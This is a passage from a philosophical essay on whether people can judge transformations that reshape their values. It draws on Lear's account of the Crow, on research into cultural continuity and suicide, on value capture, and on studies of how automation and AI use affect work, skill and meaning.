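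Adams thinks something similar is true of evils that happen to people after birth. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later seems to have had a happy life. Suppose she would have been happier if she had never been ill. Adams still thinks it would have been unreasonable for her, as an adult, to wish for that other life for her own sake, because it would have contained almost none of the projects, friendships and experiences she cared about. In his terms, it had no "self-interest relation" to her actual life.

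The link between thinking a life better and preferring it weakens with time. Someone whose plans collapsed ten years ago may still think the planned life would have been better, but be too attached to their new friends and work to want to swap. Before the collapse, they had no such reason to prefer the life they ended up with. People who live through a transformation may change in the same way, preferring the old world on the day it ends but not a decade later.

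Adams was writing about whether God wrongs people by permitting evil, and he thinks God might rightly love in advance what we can love only in retrospect. But even he holds that whether someone acted well generally depends most on what was preferable before they acted. People who plan a transformation can't excuse themselves by pointing to the attachments that others will form afterwards.

R. Jay Wallace develops this thought in his book *The View from Here* (2013). One of his main examples comes from Bernard Williams, who imagined a painter loosely based on Gauguin. The painter abandons his family in France and goes to Tahiti, where he produces the work that gives his life meaning. Williams thought that this success justified the decision, at least from the painter's point of view. Wallace thinks Williams confuses being unable to regret a decision with its being justified. Thomas Nagel,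 reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, describes Wallace's example of a friend who breaks a promise to drive you to the airport. You miss your flight, which crashes and kills everyone on board. You can't regret that the friend let you down, but the friend still shouldn't have done it.

Wallace also thinks it matters whether anyone still has a complaint. When the girl has a child at fourteen, the main complaint would belong to the child, who deserved a mother better able to care for her. But the child is glad to be alive, so she doesn't wish her mother had waited. Gauguin's family never got anything from his paintings that would lead them to drop their complaint, so Wallace thinks the painter should feel deeply ambivalent, not simply glad. In the fishing village, the grandchildren are like the girl's child, but a skipper who never finds another life he values is like Gauguin's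 family. He still has a complaint, even if his grandchildren are glad.

Wallace argues that when we love people, or the projects that give our lives meaning, we are committed to affirming whatever was necessary for them to exist. Not everything we are glad of commits us in this way. A parent can celebrate the firefighter who saved the children and still wish there had been no fire. But if a war brought together the grandparents of someone we love, we can't wish the war hadn't happened. Wallace thinks this leaves us committed to affirming terrible things that don't deserve it, and calls this a modest form of nihilism.

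Nagel finds this extravagant and suggests a "statute of limitations" on how far into the past our affirmations reach. According to a review of *The View from Here* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wallace does little to defend the claim that affirmation spreads backwards at all. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) concedes that he has no argument that it would be incoherent to love people while taking no position on whether the events that produced them should have happened. He only finds it humanly unrealistic. He also allows that people can value Venice or Newton's science and remain deeply ambivalent about the history behind them.

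That concession means that people in the new world could love their lives and still think the change shouldn't have happened. Even if Wallace is right that most of them couldn't bring themselves to wish it undone, this would only show how attached they were to their lives. A survey asking whether they would go back therefore wouldn't measure whether the change was good.

### Telling adaptation from learning

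Love makes some later approval reasonable, but that doesn't make the approval a good guide to which choice was better. Approval is less reasonable when it comes from an adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting to what is available, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster argued that satisfying such preferences is a poor measure of whether people are well off. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in rural India who had not been angry about their situation until a government programme taught them to see it as a wrong. Nussbaum therefore wants to judge societies partly by a list, which is a longer version of the common core, of things that people should be able to do and be, whatever they have come to prefer.

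People can easily misuse this idea to dismiss any contentment they don't share. Elizabeth Barnes has criticised philosophers who explain away deaf people's satisfaction with their lives as sour grapes, and Harman agrees that the satisfaction needn't involve any mistake. The charge can also go both ways, since the old world's people may think their descendants have adapted to being useless, and the descendants may think their ancestors had adapted to toil and early death.

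So we need tests that don't assume which world is better. Elster suggested that learning is harder to reverse than adaptation. Suppose a villager moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If she moves back and soon prefers the village again, her preferences probably just follow her circumstances. If she has learned something about the city, she should still know it after she returns.

We can also ask how well people understand what they gave up. Someone who can accurately describe the pleasures of fishing and still prefers the office has a better-informed preference than someone who believes fishing was only cold and dangerous. Another test is whether people keep a preference after learning how they came to have it. The women Nussbaum met became much less content once they knew what they were entitled to expect, which suggests that they hadn't protested earlier because they had adapted to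 their situation.

Elster's test may be impossible to apply after a transformation, because there may be no village to go back to. The best remaining witnesses are people who lived for years as adults in both worlds, though they will be alive for only a few decades. Their testimony is stronger if some of them chose the new world and others had no choice, because people who chose it are more likely to be the kind who would enjoy it. If both groups come to approve of the new world and can say clearly what they lost, their approval is far better evidence than the approval of grandchildren who have known only the new one.

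### Giving weight to both sets of values

Another approach is to count both standards. Pettigrew's leading example is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation for her local council. Conservation would give her more freedom to direct her own work, which suits her present values well. Police work would frustrate her as she is now. But people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and if she joined the police she would come to care more about conformity. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation would suit her today.

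In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values may change should use their present beliefs about what is likely to happen, but a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. If we leave out the past and give the two groups in the table equal weight, the old world scores (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5 and the new one scores (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5. If the old world's people get 70 percent of the weight, the old world scores 6.5 and the new one 5.5. The two worlds tie when the old world's people get 60 percent.

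The result also depends on whether the two groups' scores use the same units. One method Pettigrew considers for making scores comparable, the zero-one rule, counts each person's worst option as 0 and their best as 1. With only these two worlds to choose from, each group would give its own world 1 and the other 0, so equal weights would produce a tie.

We also have to choose whether to count people who will never exist if the society refuses the change. If it refuses, later generations will presumably keep the old values and score their world 8. If we judge each option only by the values people would have under it, refusing therefore scores 8 whatever the weights. Accepting scores a weighted average of 4 and 9, which is more than 8 only if the old values get less than 20 percent of the weight. So if we gave the old values 40 percent of the weight, we could accept the change on one way of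 counting and refuse it on the other.

Applying this proposal to a society is harder than it might seem from Pettigrew's suggestion, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, that we think of one person as "a corporate entity, a collective" of selves. If Aneri endures a frustrating year in the police, she is also the one who enjoys the career that follows. In the fishing village, the skipper endures the loss and other people get the benefit, so the weights are a matter of fairness as well as prudence.

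Philosophers disagree even about how much a single person's future values should count now. Parfit thought that our future reasons have authority over what we do today. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was only partly right, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have this authority. A person who gives no weight to their future values seems imprudent. It is less clear that a society must give weight to values that nobody will have unless it chooses to create people who hold them.

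Suppose a society counts the values of people in both the old world and the new one, and gives everyone an equal say. If the new world has ten times as many people as the old one, its values get about 91 percent of the weight, and it wins on either way of counting. A transformation could then be justified by producing enough people who approve of it, which is a worse version of the problem with nudges. Giving each generation an equal say would avoid this, but each person would then count for less when more people are alive. Pettigrew's rule also includes past selves, and if a society included its ancestors, the devout villager from 1300 would have some say over whether our own world should exist.

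A person also has better evidence than a society does. Aneri can ask serving police officers whether they changed and whether they mind, though even that evidence has limits. Sarah Moss points out that if half of all parents describe childbirth as miraculous, a woman can conclude that she has an even chance of the same experience only if she knows she isn't unusual in some relevant way. The first society to go through a particular transformation has no other society to ask, and if it looks to earlier transformations, it has to assume that its own will be similar.

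## When a people's idea of a good life no longer applies

People can judge a new world by their old values only if those values still apply there. The Crow, a nation of buffalo hunters in what is now Montana, found in the late nineteenth century that many of their values no longer applied. The United States had pressed them to give up hunting and war and settle on a reservation. Many survived, but their way of life ended. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear uses their history to ask how people should face the possible collapse of their culture.

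### Why nothing happened after the buffalo went away

The Crow followed the herds, so the boundaries of their hunting grounds kept moving, and they had to make rival tribes respect each new one. A warrior could do this by planting a coup-stick in the ground in front of the enemy. The stick marked a line, and once he had planted it he had to win or die there. Counting coups meant performing brave acts of this kind, such as striking an enemy before killing him, and later recounting them to the community.

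Every Crow person's life centred on war. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century, reported that girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, that women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and that people prayed mainly for success in war.

In the late 1920s Plenty Coups, the last great Crow chief, told his biographer that his people had lost heart when the buffalo went away. He added, "After this nothing happened." Lear considers what this could mean if it were literally true, rather than a description of depression. On this reading, the Crow could no longer perform, or even fail at, the acts that had counted as events in their way of life.

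Lear compares two ways of being unable to order a buffalo burger. In the first, the waiter explains that someone has killed the last buffalo. In the second, restaurants no longer exist and nobody knows what "ordering" means. The Crow were in the second position. A ban alone wouldn't have put them there, because a warrior who defied it and went to prison would still have shown courage. But once intertribal war was over, no enemy would treat a stick in the ground as a boundary. A man could have made the same movements, but they would only have been, in Lear's words, "a somewhat pathetic expression of nostalgia".

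### How losing a standard differs from doing worse by it

One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." Suppose the government had treated the Crow generously, so that every family had plenty of food, good medicine and no enemies. Their health and safety would have improved, but a former warrior still couldn't have said whether he was living well. He had learned to judge a life by courage in battle, and he could no longer either meet that standard or fall short of it. In the earlier example, the people of the old world gave the new one 4 out of 10, but the warrior couldn't have given any score on the question that mattered most to him.

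Someone who measures outcomes by total wellbeing could reply that confusion and shame also lower wellbeing, and that we can subtract them like any other loss. Lear's account doesn't rule this out, but it suggests that the loss would be unusually hard to make up for, because people who don't know what counts as success can't say what would compensate them for not having it.

The philosopher Charles Taylor, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books (2007), explains why people in modern societies find this hard to grasp. If classical concerts ended tomorrow, a virtuoso violinist would suffer badly but could still be a good spouse, belong to a church or earn a living. Crow life wasn't divided into separate parts like this. Even being a father lost much of its meaning when a man couldn't pass on the skills of a warrior. Taylor adds that people in modern economies prize the ability to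 reinvent oneself, so outsiders easily believe they are doing the victims of cultural collapse a favour. He sees milder versions of this loss in the mining villages of Wales and West Virginia.

Taylor's comparison seems right, but it is less comforting than it first appears. The violinist copes because most of her world is still there. A transformation could end the main practices of a modern society all at once, leaving her much less to fall back on.

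### Hoping for something nobody can describe yet

Plenty Coups's answer came from a dream he had while following the Crow custom of seeking revelations in the wilderness. In the dream, a storm left only the chickadee's tree standing. The Crow took this to mean that their way of life would end, but they could survive if they watched and learned from others as the chickadee does.

Lear calls the resulting attitude radical hope, in which people hope for something good that they don't yet have the concepts to understand. Plenty Coups hoped that the Crow would again live well as Crow, but he couldn't have said what living well would consist of. A fishing family who hope that the fish will come back, by contrast, know what they want.

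Radical hope requires people to admit that the old life is over, but they don't have to think success is likely. An optimist, by contrast, expects things to turn out well and may refuse to look at how bad they are. In the University of Notre Dame's interview *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear described Plenty Coups as someone who acknowledged the devastation and refused to despair.

Lear also argues that this took courage, though not the kind the Crow had always admired. He borrows Aristotle's idea that courage lies between cowardice and rashness. For a Crow warrior, courage meant specific acts, such as standing by his stick. Lear describes a "thinner" courage that doesn't depend on any particular setting. People have it if they face their situation clearly and act on their best understanding of what is good, knowing they may be wrong. Lear thinks everyone needs some of this courage, because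 all human beings long for things they don't fully understand.

Plenty Coups's hope shaped his policies. He had the Crow fight alongside the United States against rival tribes, and said they did so because it was the only course that might save their country, not out of love for white people. He led his people into farming, and told the young to go to university so that nobody could use knowledge against them. In the early twentieth century he took delegations to Washington that successfully lobbied for the Crow to keep control of large territories. He laid his coup-stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, which Lear reads as a last planting of the stick, since giving it up helped to protect Crow land.

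Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief who had led his people to victory over General Custer at the Little Bighorn in 1876, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. The American and Canadian governments' record of broken agreements strongly supports this view. Lear declines to say who was right. Taylor thinks the book nevertheless shows that Plenty Coups was more realistic, because his cooperation was wary and had a clear purpose.

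The outcome is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Plenty Coups could offer the United States help against the Sioux, and Sitting Bull, as a Sioux, couldn't. If the government had broken its word to the Crow as well, his policy might now look naive, although it would have been just as brave.

### Doubts about radical hope

If people can't describe what they are hoping for, radical hope is hard to tell from wishful thinking until the outcome is known. Lear requires people to see their situation clearly, which rules out a leader who denies that the buffalo are gone. But two leaders could both accept that loss and still hope for incompatible futures, and Lear's account offers no way to choose between them. He also based his account on a people who kept much of their land, and others may have hoped just as bravely and lost everything.

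Taylor accepts that people can hope for something they can't define, but is less sure that they can sustain that hope without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience. Plenty Coups believed that God protected the Crow. In a review of *Radical Hope*, Andrea Tucker makes the related complaint that Lear won't decide between a spiritual and a psychological explanation of the dream, and that in practice he relies only on the psychological one. If the faith was essential, people who don't share it can't simply adopt the same hope.

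Sherman (2009), in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, places the book within ancient Greek ethics, which asks how to live well and what sort of person does so. She also finds in the book a question associated with Wittgenstein, about what it means for a nation to "go on" when it has lost the concepts it used to judge whether it was doing so. If Crow children farm, attend university and vote, someone might say that the Crow have continued in a new form, or that a different people has taken their place. The old concepts can't settle which description is right, because they don't cover this case.

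Sherman observes that Lear takes a first-personal point of view, in which the Crow ask how they should live, rather than a second-personal one, which concerns what people owe each other. This leaves him open to the objection that his reading makes conquest look like fate. Hunters killed the buffalo, and the US government outlawed the wars that gave Crow courage its meaning. By focusing mainly on how the victims should respond, Lear may treat these acts as though no one were responsible for them. His praise for people who adapt could also serve the interests of those who forced them to adapt.

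Lear anticipated part of this objection. He granted that someone might call Plenty Coups's hope too complacent about the evil done to the Crow, but replied that it was still a remarkable achievement because it avoided despair. This defends Plenty Coups but doesn't fully answer the objection. People can admire how someone bears an injury and still insist that the injury is the main moral fact. Whoever caused a culture's collapse, its people have to work out how to live afterward, but finding a good way to live doesn't make the collapse any more acceptable.

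### What became of counting coups

In the University of Notre Dame interview, Lear said he didn't claim to know what Plenty Coups really meant. When he presented the book on the Crow reservation, he told the tribal elders that he was Jewish, and they wanted to know how the Jews had managed not to die out. They weren't sure the Crow would still be there in fifty years.

Years later Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, after a year-long struggle over who would control its content. Seventy Crow people came to celebrate, and a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear took this literally. He thought the concept of counting coups had come back to life in a form Plenty Coups could never have imagined but would have recognised.

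The leader was a Crow speaking to another Crow at a Crow ceremony, so outsiders are badly placed to say that he misused his own people's word. A sceptic could still call it a metaphor, like describing a good lawyer as a gladiator. If the leader was right, old standards can sometimes return even after they have become impossible to apply, though this one took about a century, too late for anyone who had lost it. Lear returns to some of these themes in *Imagining the End: Mourning and Ethical Life* (2022), a book about mourning.

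### Cultural continuity and youth suicide

Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), looked for measurable effects of cultural loss. They think people who have suicidal thoughts usually don't act on them because they care about who they will become, and that young people can lose this concern if their culture is in disarray. In earlier interviews, 84 percent of about 50 actively suicidal adolescents could give no reason for thinking they stayed the same person over time, while all the adolescents in psychiatric hospitals who weren't suicidal could give one.

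For the main study, they used the coroner's records of every suicide in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. Among First Nations people aged 15 to 24, the rate was 108.4 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24.0 for all young people in the province. They then compared the province's 196 bands, or local First Nations communities, using six signs that a band was rebuilding its culture or regaining control of its affairs.

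| Sign | Youth suicide rate where present | Youth suicide rate where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early land claims | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most children in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural buildings | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

The rate was 137.5 in communities with none of the six and zero in those with all of them.

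Chandler and Lalonde stress that 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides, but this is less striking than it seems. An average band had only about 90 young people, so even if the risk had been the same everywhere, roughly 120 bands would have had none in five years by chance. The result for self-government is more convincing, although it rests on just two deaths among 2,201 young people. At the rate found elsewhere, there would have been about 13.

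The best evidence that the differences are real is that they lasted. In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations* (2008), Chandler and Lalonde repeated the analysis for 1993 to 2000 and generally found high and low suicide rates in the same communities as before. Each of the six signs was again associated with lower rates. Poverty explained little, since the correlation between a band's economic position and its suicide rate was only 0.11. The chapter claims that over 90 percent of the earlier youth suicides occurred in fewer than 10 percent of the bands, but the original figures rule this out. There were 97 deaths, and 85 bands had at least one, so the 19 worst-affected bands can't have had more than 31 between them.

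Communities with fewer troubles may find it easier to win self-government, so these findings don't show that cultural continuity prevents suicide. It is also unclear how far the six signs measure culture. Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, suggest that they may partly measure self-determination, and *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* classes only the cultural buildings as cultural affirmation. The suicide rate was 23 percent lower in communities with those buildings and 85 percent lower in communities with self-government. Control may therefore matter more than keeping traditions, but the data can't fully separate the two because every community with self-government also had at least one of the other signs.

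Language is a more direct measure of culture, and the results are mixed. Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde (2007), in *Aboriginal Language Knowledge and Youth Suicide*, found a youth suicide rate about six times lower in bands where more than half the members knew their language. Oster and colleagues found less diabetes in Alberta First Nations where more people knew their language, even after adjusting for income, unemployment and schooling. Their study covered 31 First Nations and couldn't adjust for age, which strongly affects diabetes risk.

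*Suicide rates for young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people* (Gibson, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) examined suicides at ages 10 to 19 in Queensland, Australia, from 2001 to 2015. According to Griffith University, the rate was 44 percent lower in communities with high levels of cultural connection. But MJA's *Cultural connection may reduce First Nations youth suicide rate* reports that the share of people speaking an Indigenous language made no significant difference. The rate was over 2.5 times higher where people reported more discrimination. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents*, which followed individual children, found no protective effect from how much they valued their cultural identity, at least as their parents judged it.

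None of these studies includes a people who gave up their way of life willingly. Canadian officials banned First Nations languages, made religious practices a crime and took away parents' right to raise their own children. The high suicide rates therefore reflect both the loss of a culture and the way it was taken, and the studies can't show how much harm each caused. If control protects people, a society that chose its own transformation might suffer much less. But its people might still no longer know what counted as living well.

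## How new technology undoes things people value

Other people forced the Crow out of their way of life, but new technology can end things people value without anyone intending harm. People who buy washing machines, for example, don't mean to end the gossip at the village fountain. How a loss happens affects whether it can be reversed. A good that has only become rare can come back, but one that depended on a need may be gone for as long as machines meet that need.

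### When people stop needing something

Many good examples come from Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps that the philosopher Lederman describes in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, drawing on visits to his wife's family. Chestnuts were once so important to the diet there that one village has a "bread street" lined with chestnut trees, and the local dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried ones and porridge made from the flour. Now food is plentiful and some young people buy their chestnuts in a shop. Knowing all about chestnuts has lost most of its point, even though they are as good as ever. Abundance may be doing the same to letters of condolence, which comfort people partly because the writer took trouble over them. They may comfort people less if they suspect that a chatbot wrote the letter in seconds.

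New technology can also make a skill obsolete. William Shanks, a British mathematician, calculated π to 707 digits by hand in 1873, though he made a mistake at the 527th. He then spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the primes up to 110,000. By the 1940s, a machine could have made the table in a day. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living*, describes people in their fifties in publishing, music and advertising whose careers are collapsing, partly because of generative AI.

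Other practices end because they depend on people doing them together. People born in the village of Sellero in 1910 washed their clothes at public fountains, and their grandchildren grew up with washing machines. Anyone could still take their laundry to the fountain, but there would be nobody to talk to. Such a practice can end even if everyone misses it, because each household saves time by washing at home and no household can bring the others back by itself. The valley's dialects are now disappearing in the same way. Every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has a name, but young people don't use the names because they drive up too fast.

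Technology can also end people's dependence on one another, and this is often a gain. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes research on American car dealers. Before about 2000, customers knew little about prices and found it hard to leave a negotiation, and salespeople often lied to them. Once customers could compare prices online and hang up the phone, salespeople became more honest. Few people would want that dependence back. But a programmer who now asks an AI system for help instead of asking a colleague ends a small dependence of a different kind. The colleague avoids an interruption but loses a chance to be useful, which is one of the goods Katja Grace expected to miss.

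### When a number takes the place of a value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen tells of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera, because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives three conditions for what happened to them:

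1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, which is usually simplified and often a number.
3. That version, just as it stands, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Using a number as a rough guide doesn't meet the third condition. Someone who aims for a daily step count, but stops every few months to ask whether they feel any better, still controls how they use it. Capture can also be subtler. An academic might sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her articles by how often others cite it. Her stated values haven't changed, but the citation count now determines what she writes.

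Nguyen's main historical example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine US News and World Report. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving poor communities, and choosing among them made students think about what they wanted from a legal career. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that most students came to choose by rank and most schools gave up their distinctive missions. The schools may only have been responding to incentives, since a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Nguyen thinks the students are the clearer case, because most seemed to care about the rank itself.

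People often agree to this kind of capture, and a Fitbit does get them to walk more, so it isn't obvious what is wrong with it. Nguyen argues that institutions need measures that stay stable and are easy to record for large numbers of people. A company can sell a watch that counts steps, but not one that measures the calm of paddling a canoe across a lake. So people who adopt the measure lose whatever is hardest to count, and they stop adjusting their values to their own lives. This seems right to me, and it makes value capture unusually hard to notice, because people who have come to want only what the number measures are satisfied with the result, whereas the German foresters' mistake showed when the trees died.

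Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) reports that Nguyen has written a book on the subject, *The Score*. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) makes a similar complaint about AI in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, where she objects to calling a machine "superhuman" for solving problems faster than people do. In her view, today's systems have no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence, so the label hides the things about being human that we care about. She also attacks definitions of intelligence based on economically valuable work. Anyone who accepts such a definition is already measuring people by their output, so a machine that produces more looks like a better person.

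Some of her essay is open to challenge. Whether machines could be conscious is disputed, and her claim that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI gets harder to defend as the systems improve. But her objection to the measure doesn't depend on how well machines perform. Its weakness is practical, since a translator who knows that her worth isn't measured in words per hour may still lose her job to a program that translates faster.

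### When a moral rule loses what supported it

Danaher and Sætra sort the ways technology changes moral beliefs into three groups. It affects decisions, by changing people's options or how hard they are to take. It affects relationships, by making new ones possible, changing what people expect of each other, or shifting power between them. It also affects perception, as when ultrasound pictures led parents to see a foetus as a separate patient.

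Contraception is the standard example of a technology that weakens a norm by making it less risky to break. By some estimates, it cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from at least 85 percent to under 5 percent. That risk was one reason for the taboo on sex outside marriage, and the taboo faded once the risk fell. Some of the people who used the new freedom had children anyway, and as more children were born to unmarried parents, the stigma against having children outside marriage also weakened, which nobody had planned.

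Mobile phones have led people to expect answers to their messages even from someone who is out. When telephones were fixed to the wall, nobody blamed someone for missing a call while out. Now people have to justify being unreachable. Some countries have responded by restricting out-of-hours email from employers, which suggests that people can sometimes use the law to restore a protection that technology has removed.

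Some of these changes are plainly for the better. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) examines four historical episodes of radical moral change. According to Downes' summary, better pistols contributed to one of them, the decline of duelling. The benefit of washing machines is more disputed. They may have freed women to work outside the home, but some historians think people began to expect cleaner clothes, so women did as much washing as before.

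Whether the end of a rule is a loss depends on what the rule was for. If the taboo on sex before marriage existed only to prevent unwanted pregnancies, contraception made it pointless, and giving it up was no loss. People who valued chastity for its own sake would disagree. Danaher and Sætra leave this open because they describe changes in what people believe is good and right, and take no position on whether moral truth changes.

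Swierstra (2013) points out in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* that people need norms and values to discuss whether a technology is desirable, but the technology may unsettle those same norms. He advises people to develop "moral resilience" and to learn as things change, because rigid morals won't be adequate. This advice is sensible but limited. People who adapt well can adapt to bad arrangements as easily as to good ones, so resilience doesn't help them decide which changes to refuse.

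### Goods that have become rare and goods that need a need

Some of the goods in these examples have only become rarer. Anyone can still write by hand and get much of what people always got from it. Other goods depend on someone needing the result. A doctor can't keep curing a disease that no longer exists, even if she enjoyed the work. To tell these two kinds of goods apart, we can imagine someone continuing an activity while knowing that a machine could do it better for free, and ask what would be missing.

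Machines that outplay people would not undo much of what people value in chess. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and Lederman observes that the game has never been more popular. But Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, lost to a Google program in 2016 and later retired, because even the best human player would now face "an entity that cannot be defeated". He seems to have valued being the best at Go, which a machine can take away, whereas most players only want a good game. One of Lederman's readers adds that computers have made the world chess championship duller by turning much of it into technical preparation, and that some players have switched to a version with shuffled starting positions.

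Craft is a more mixed case, because some of what people value in it can survive when the work is no longer needed. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people could find purpose in "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He called these games, though they include feats such as walking to the South Pole. A potter could go on throwing pots in this spirit and keep the skill, the absorption and the beauty of the pots. But a carpenter who was proud of keeping his neighbours' roofs from leaking would lose that source of pride, even if he kept his skill.

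Lederman grew up thinking of discovery as one of the grand prizes of life, and he takes seriously the idea that its loss would be irreparable. Nobody can be the first to see a territory that someone has already seen, so if machines found everything first, people would have nothing left to discover. He rejects the idea by imagining that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Learning this wouldn't make us think any less of Fleming's life, since he still saved a great many people. Lederman concludes that discovery matters because of the joy, the understanding, or the problem it solves, rather than because someone came first.

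The example is a good argument against valuing being first, but it is less reassuring than Lederman suggests. The alien never brought penicillin to Earth, so people here still needed Fleming's discovery. A machine that made the discovery would also cure the patients. A human who found the same drug a year later might enjoy the work and understand the chemistry, but would save nobody. After automation, people could still gain understanding, as a student does by working through an old proof, but they would no longer be contributing. Lederman feels this loss himself, and says he was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it.

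He also fears losing the feeling of being part of a common effort, which doesn't depend on his own achievements. He has that feeling because he understands enough of the best current research, even though he can't follow every detail. Even spectators would lose it if the work of machines became as incomprehensible to people as ours is to cockroaches, a comparison he takes from Douglas Hofstadter.

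Care is the hardest case. Bostrom suggests in *Deep Utopia* that loving parents might eventually leave child-rearing to robots, which would never snap at a child as parents sometimes do, and that a parent who insisted on doing the work would be selfish. Lederman replies that many of the needs involved are small, and that the value of helping each other may outweigh the drawback of doing it worse. A stronger reply is that part of what a child wants is for this particular parent to come at night, which no robot can supply, however patient. Someone with a broken leg, by contrast, mainly wants it set well. Some care would therefore still need people in a world of perfect machines, but much of what nurses and doctors do would not.

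Lederman agrees that service, meaning work that meets other people's real needs, is good in itself and that a world without it would lack something. But he denies that the loss would outweigh the gains. He points out that most people's jobs are bad, and says it would be a strange narcissism to regret the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. He compares his own feeling to grief for the valley's dialects. Old people there miss them but don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. I find this persuasive about disease but less so about small needs. Nobody suffers much from needing help to move a sofa, and a world could keep needs like that without being cruel.

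### Whether anything can make up for lost work

A common answer to worries about automation is that people can find meaning outside work. Max Tegmark lists sports, hobbies, learning, families and religious groups. John Danaher goes further, arguing that work is bad for most people most of the time, so automation would free them for something better. The economist Daniel Susskind argues that work matters to people now because they spend most of their lives at it, and that in a differently organised society they would find meaning in whatever filled their time.

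Scripter accepts that the link between work and meaning depends on circumstances, but thinks this counts against the optimists for the time being. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an activity gives meaning to someone's life depends on the society around them and on the commitments they have built up over the years.
2. Present societies treat a job as proof that a person contributes, and many people have built their identities around their jobs.
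3. AI may remove whole kinds of work suddenly.
4. Other activities will still exist, but many of the people who lose their work won't be able to get the same meaning from them.
5. So the existence of other sources of meaning doesn't show that those people's loss can be made good.

For the second premise, Scripter draws on the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who link job losses in working-class America to the decline of marriage and community and to rising deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol. He also cites philosophers who hold that people's lives get their meaning from long-term projects or from identities they value. Someone who has spent thirty years becoming a designer may have neither the training nor the wish to become a musician. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem, and it is why he doubts that a guaranteed income would be enough.

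Scripter's account also differs from Jonathan Lear's account of the Crow. Santiago Mejia has used Lear's work to argue that mass unemployment would leave people unable to make sense of their lives. Scripter replies that an economist who lost her job to a machine might understand what had happened, and it would hurt just as much. He is probably right about the economist, but his example shows only that understanding the cause of a loss doesn't repair it. She might still not know what would now count as a good life, which was the former Crow warrior's difficulty.

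Scripter's argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which he supports less firmly than his conclusion requires. He says that some losses cannot be made up, but he also allows that people can form new projects and identities, though doing so is often difficult and slow. He has shown that nobody can guarantee a replacement, which is weaker than showing that there won't be one. How many people would recover, and how soon, is an empirical question. The German men who adapted very little to unemployment are some evidence for his view.

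The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, because they are mostly talking about different people. Scripter limits his argument to a transitional period in which many people still work, while Susskind is thinking of people who grow up without work. Both could be right, in which case the loss would be severe for one or two generations and then end. If any loss lasts, it would be the loss of being needed, which Danaher's hobbies and clubs replace only if their members need one another.

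### What researchers have measured so far

Recent studies of AI users provide evidence about a few of these mechanisms. The most worrying suggests that using AI may weaken doctors' own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the change, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. But the study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the workload or in the patients could explain some of the fall.

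In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Assisted programmers who asked for explanations did better than those who just had the assistant write the code, so the harm seems to depend on how people use the assistant.

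*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants who did one task with AI and then a different task alone found the second task less interesting and more boring than people who had worked alone throughout. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that, in 37 of 45 comparisons, ideas were less varied when people used ChatGPT. Different people kept getting the same ideas, though each person's ideas may have been good.

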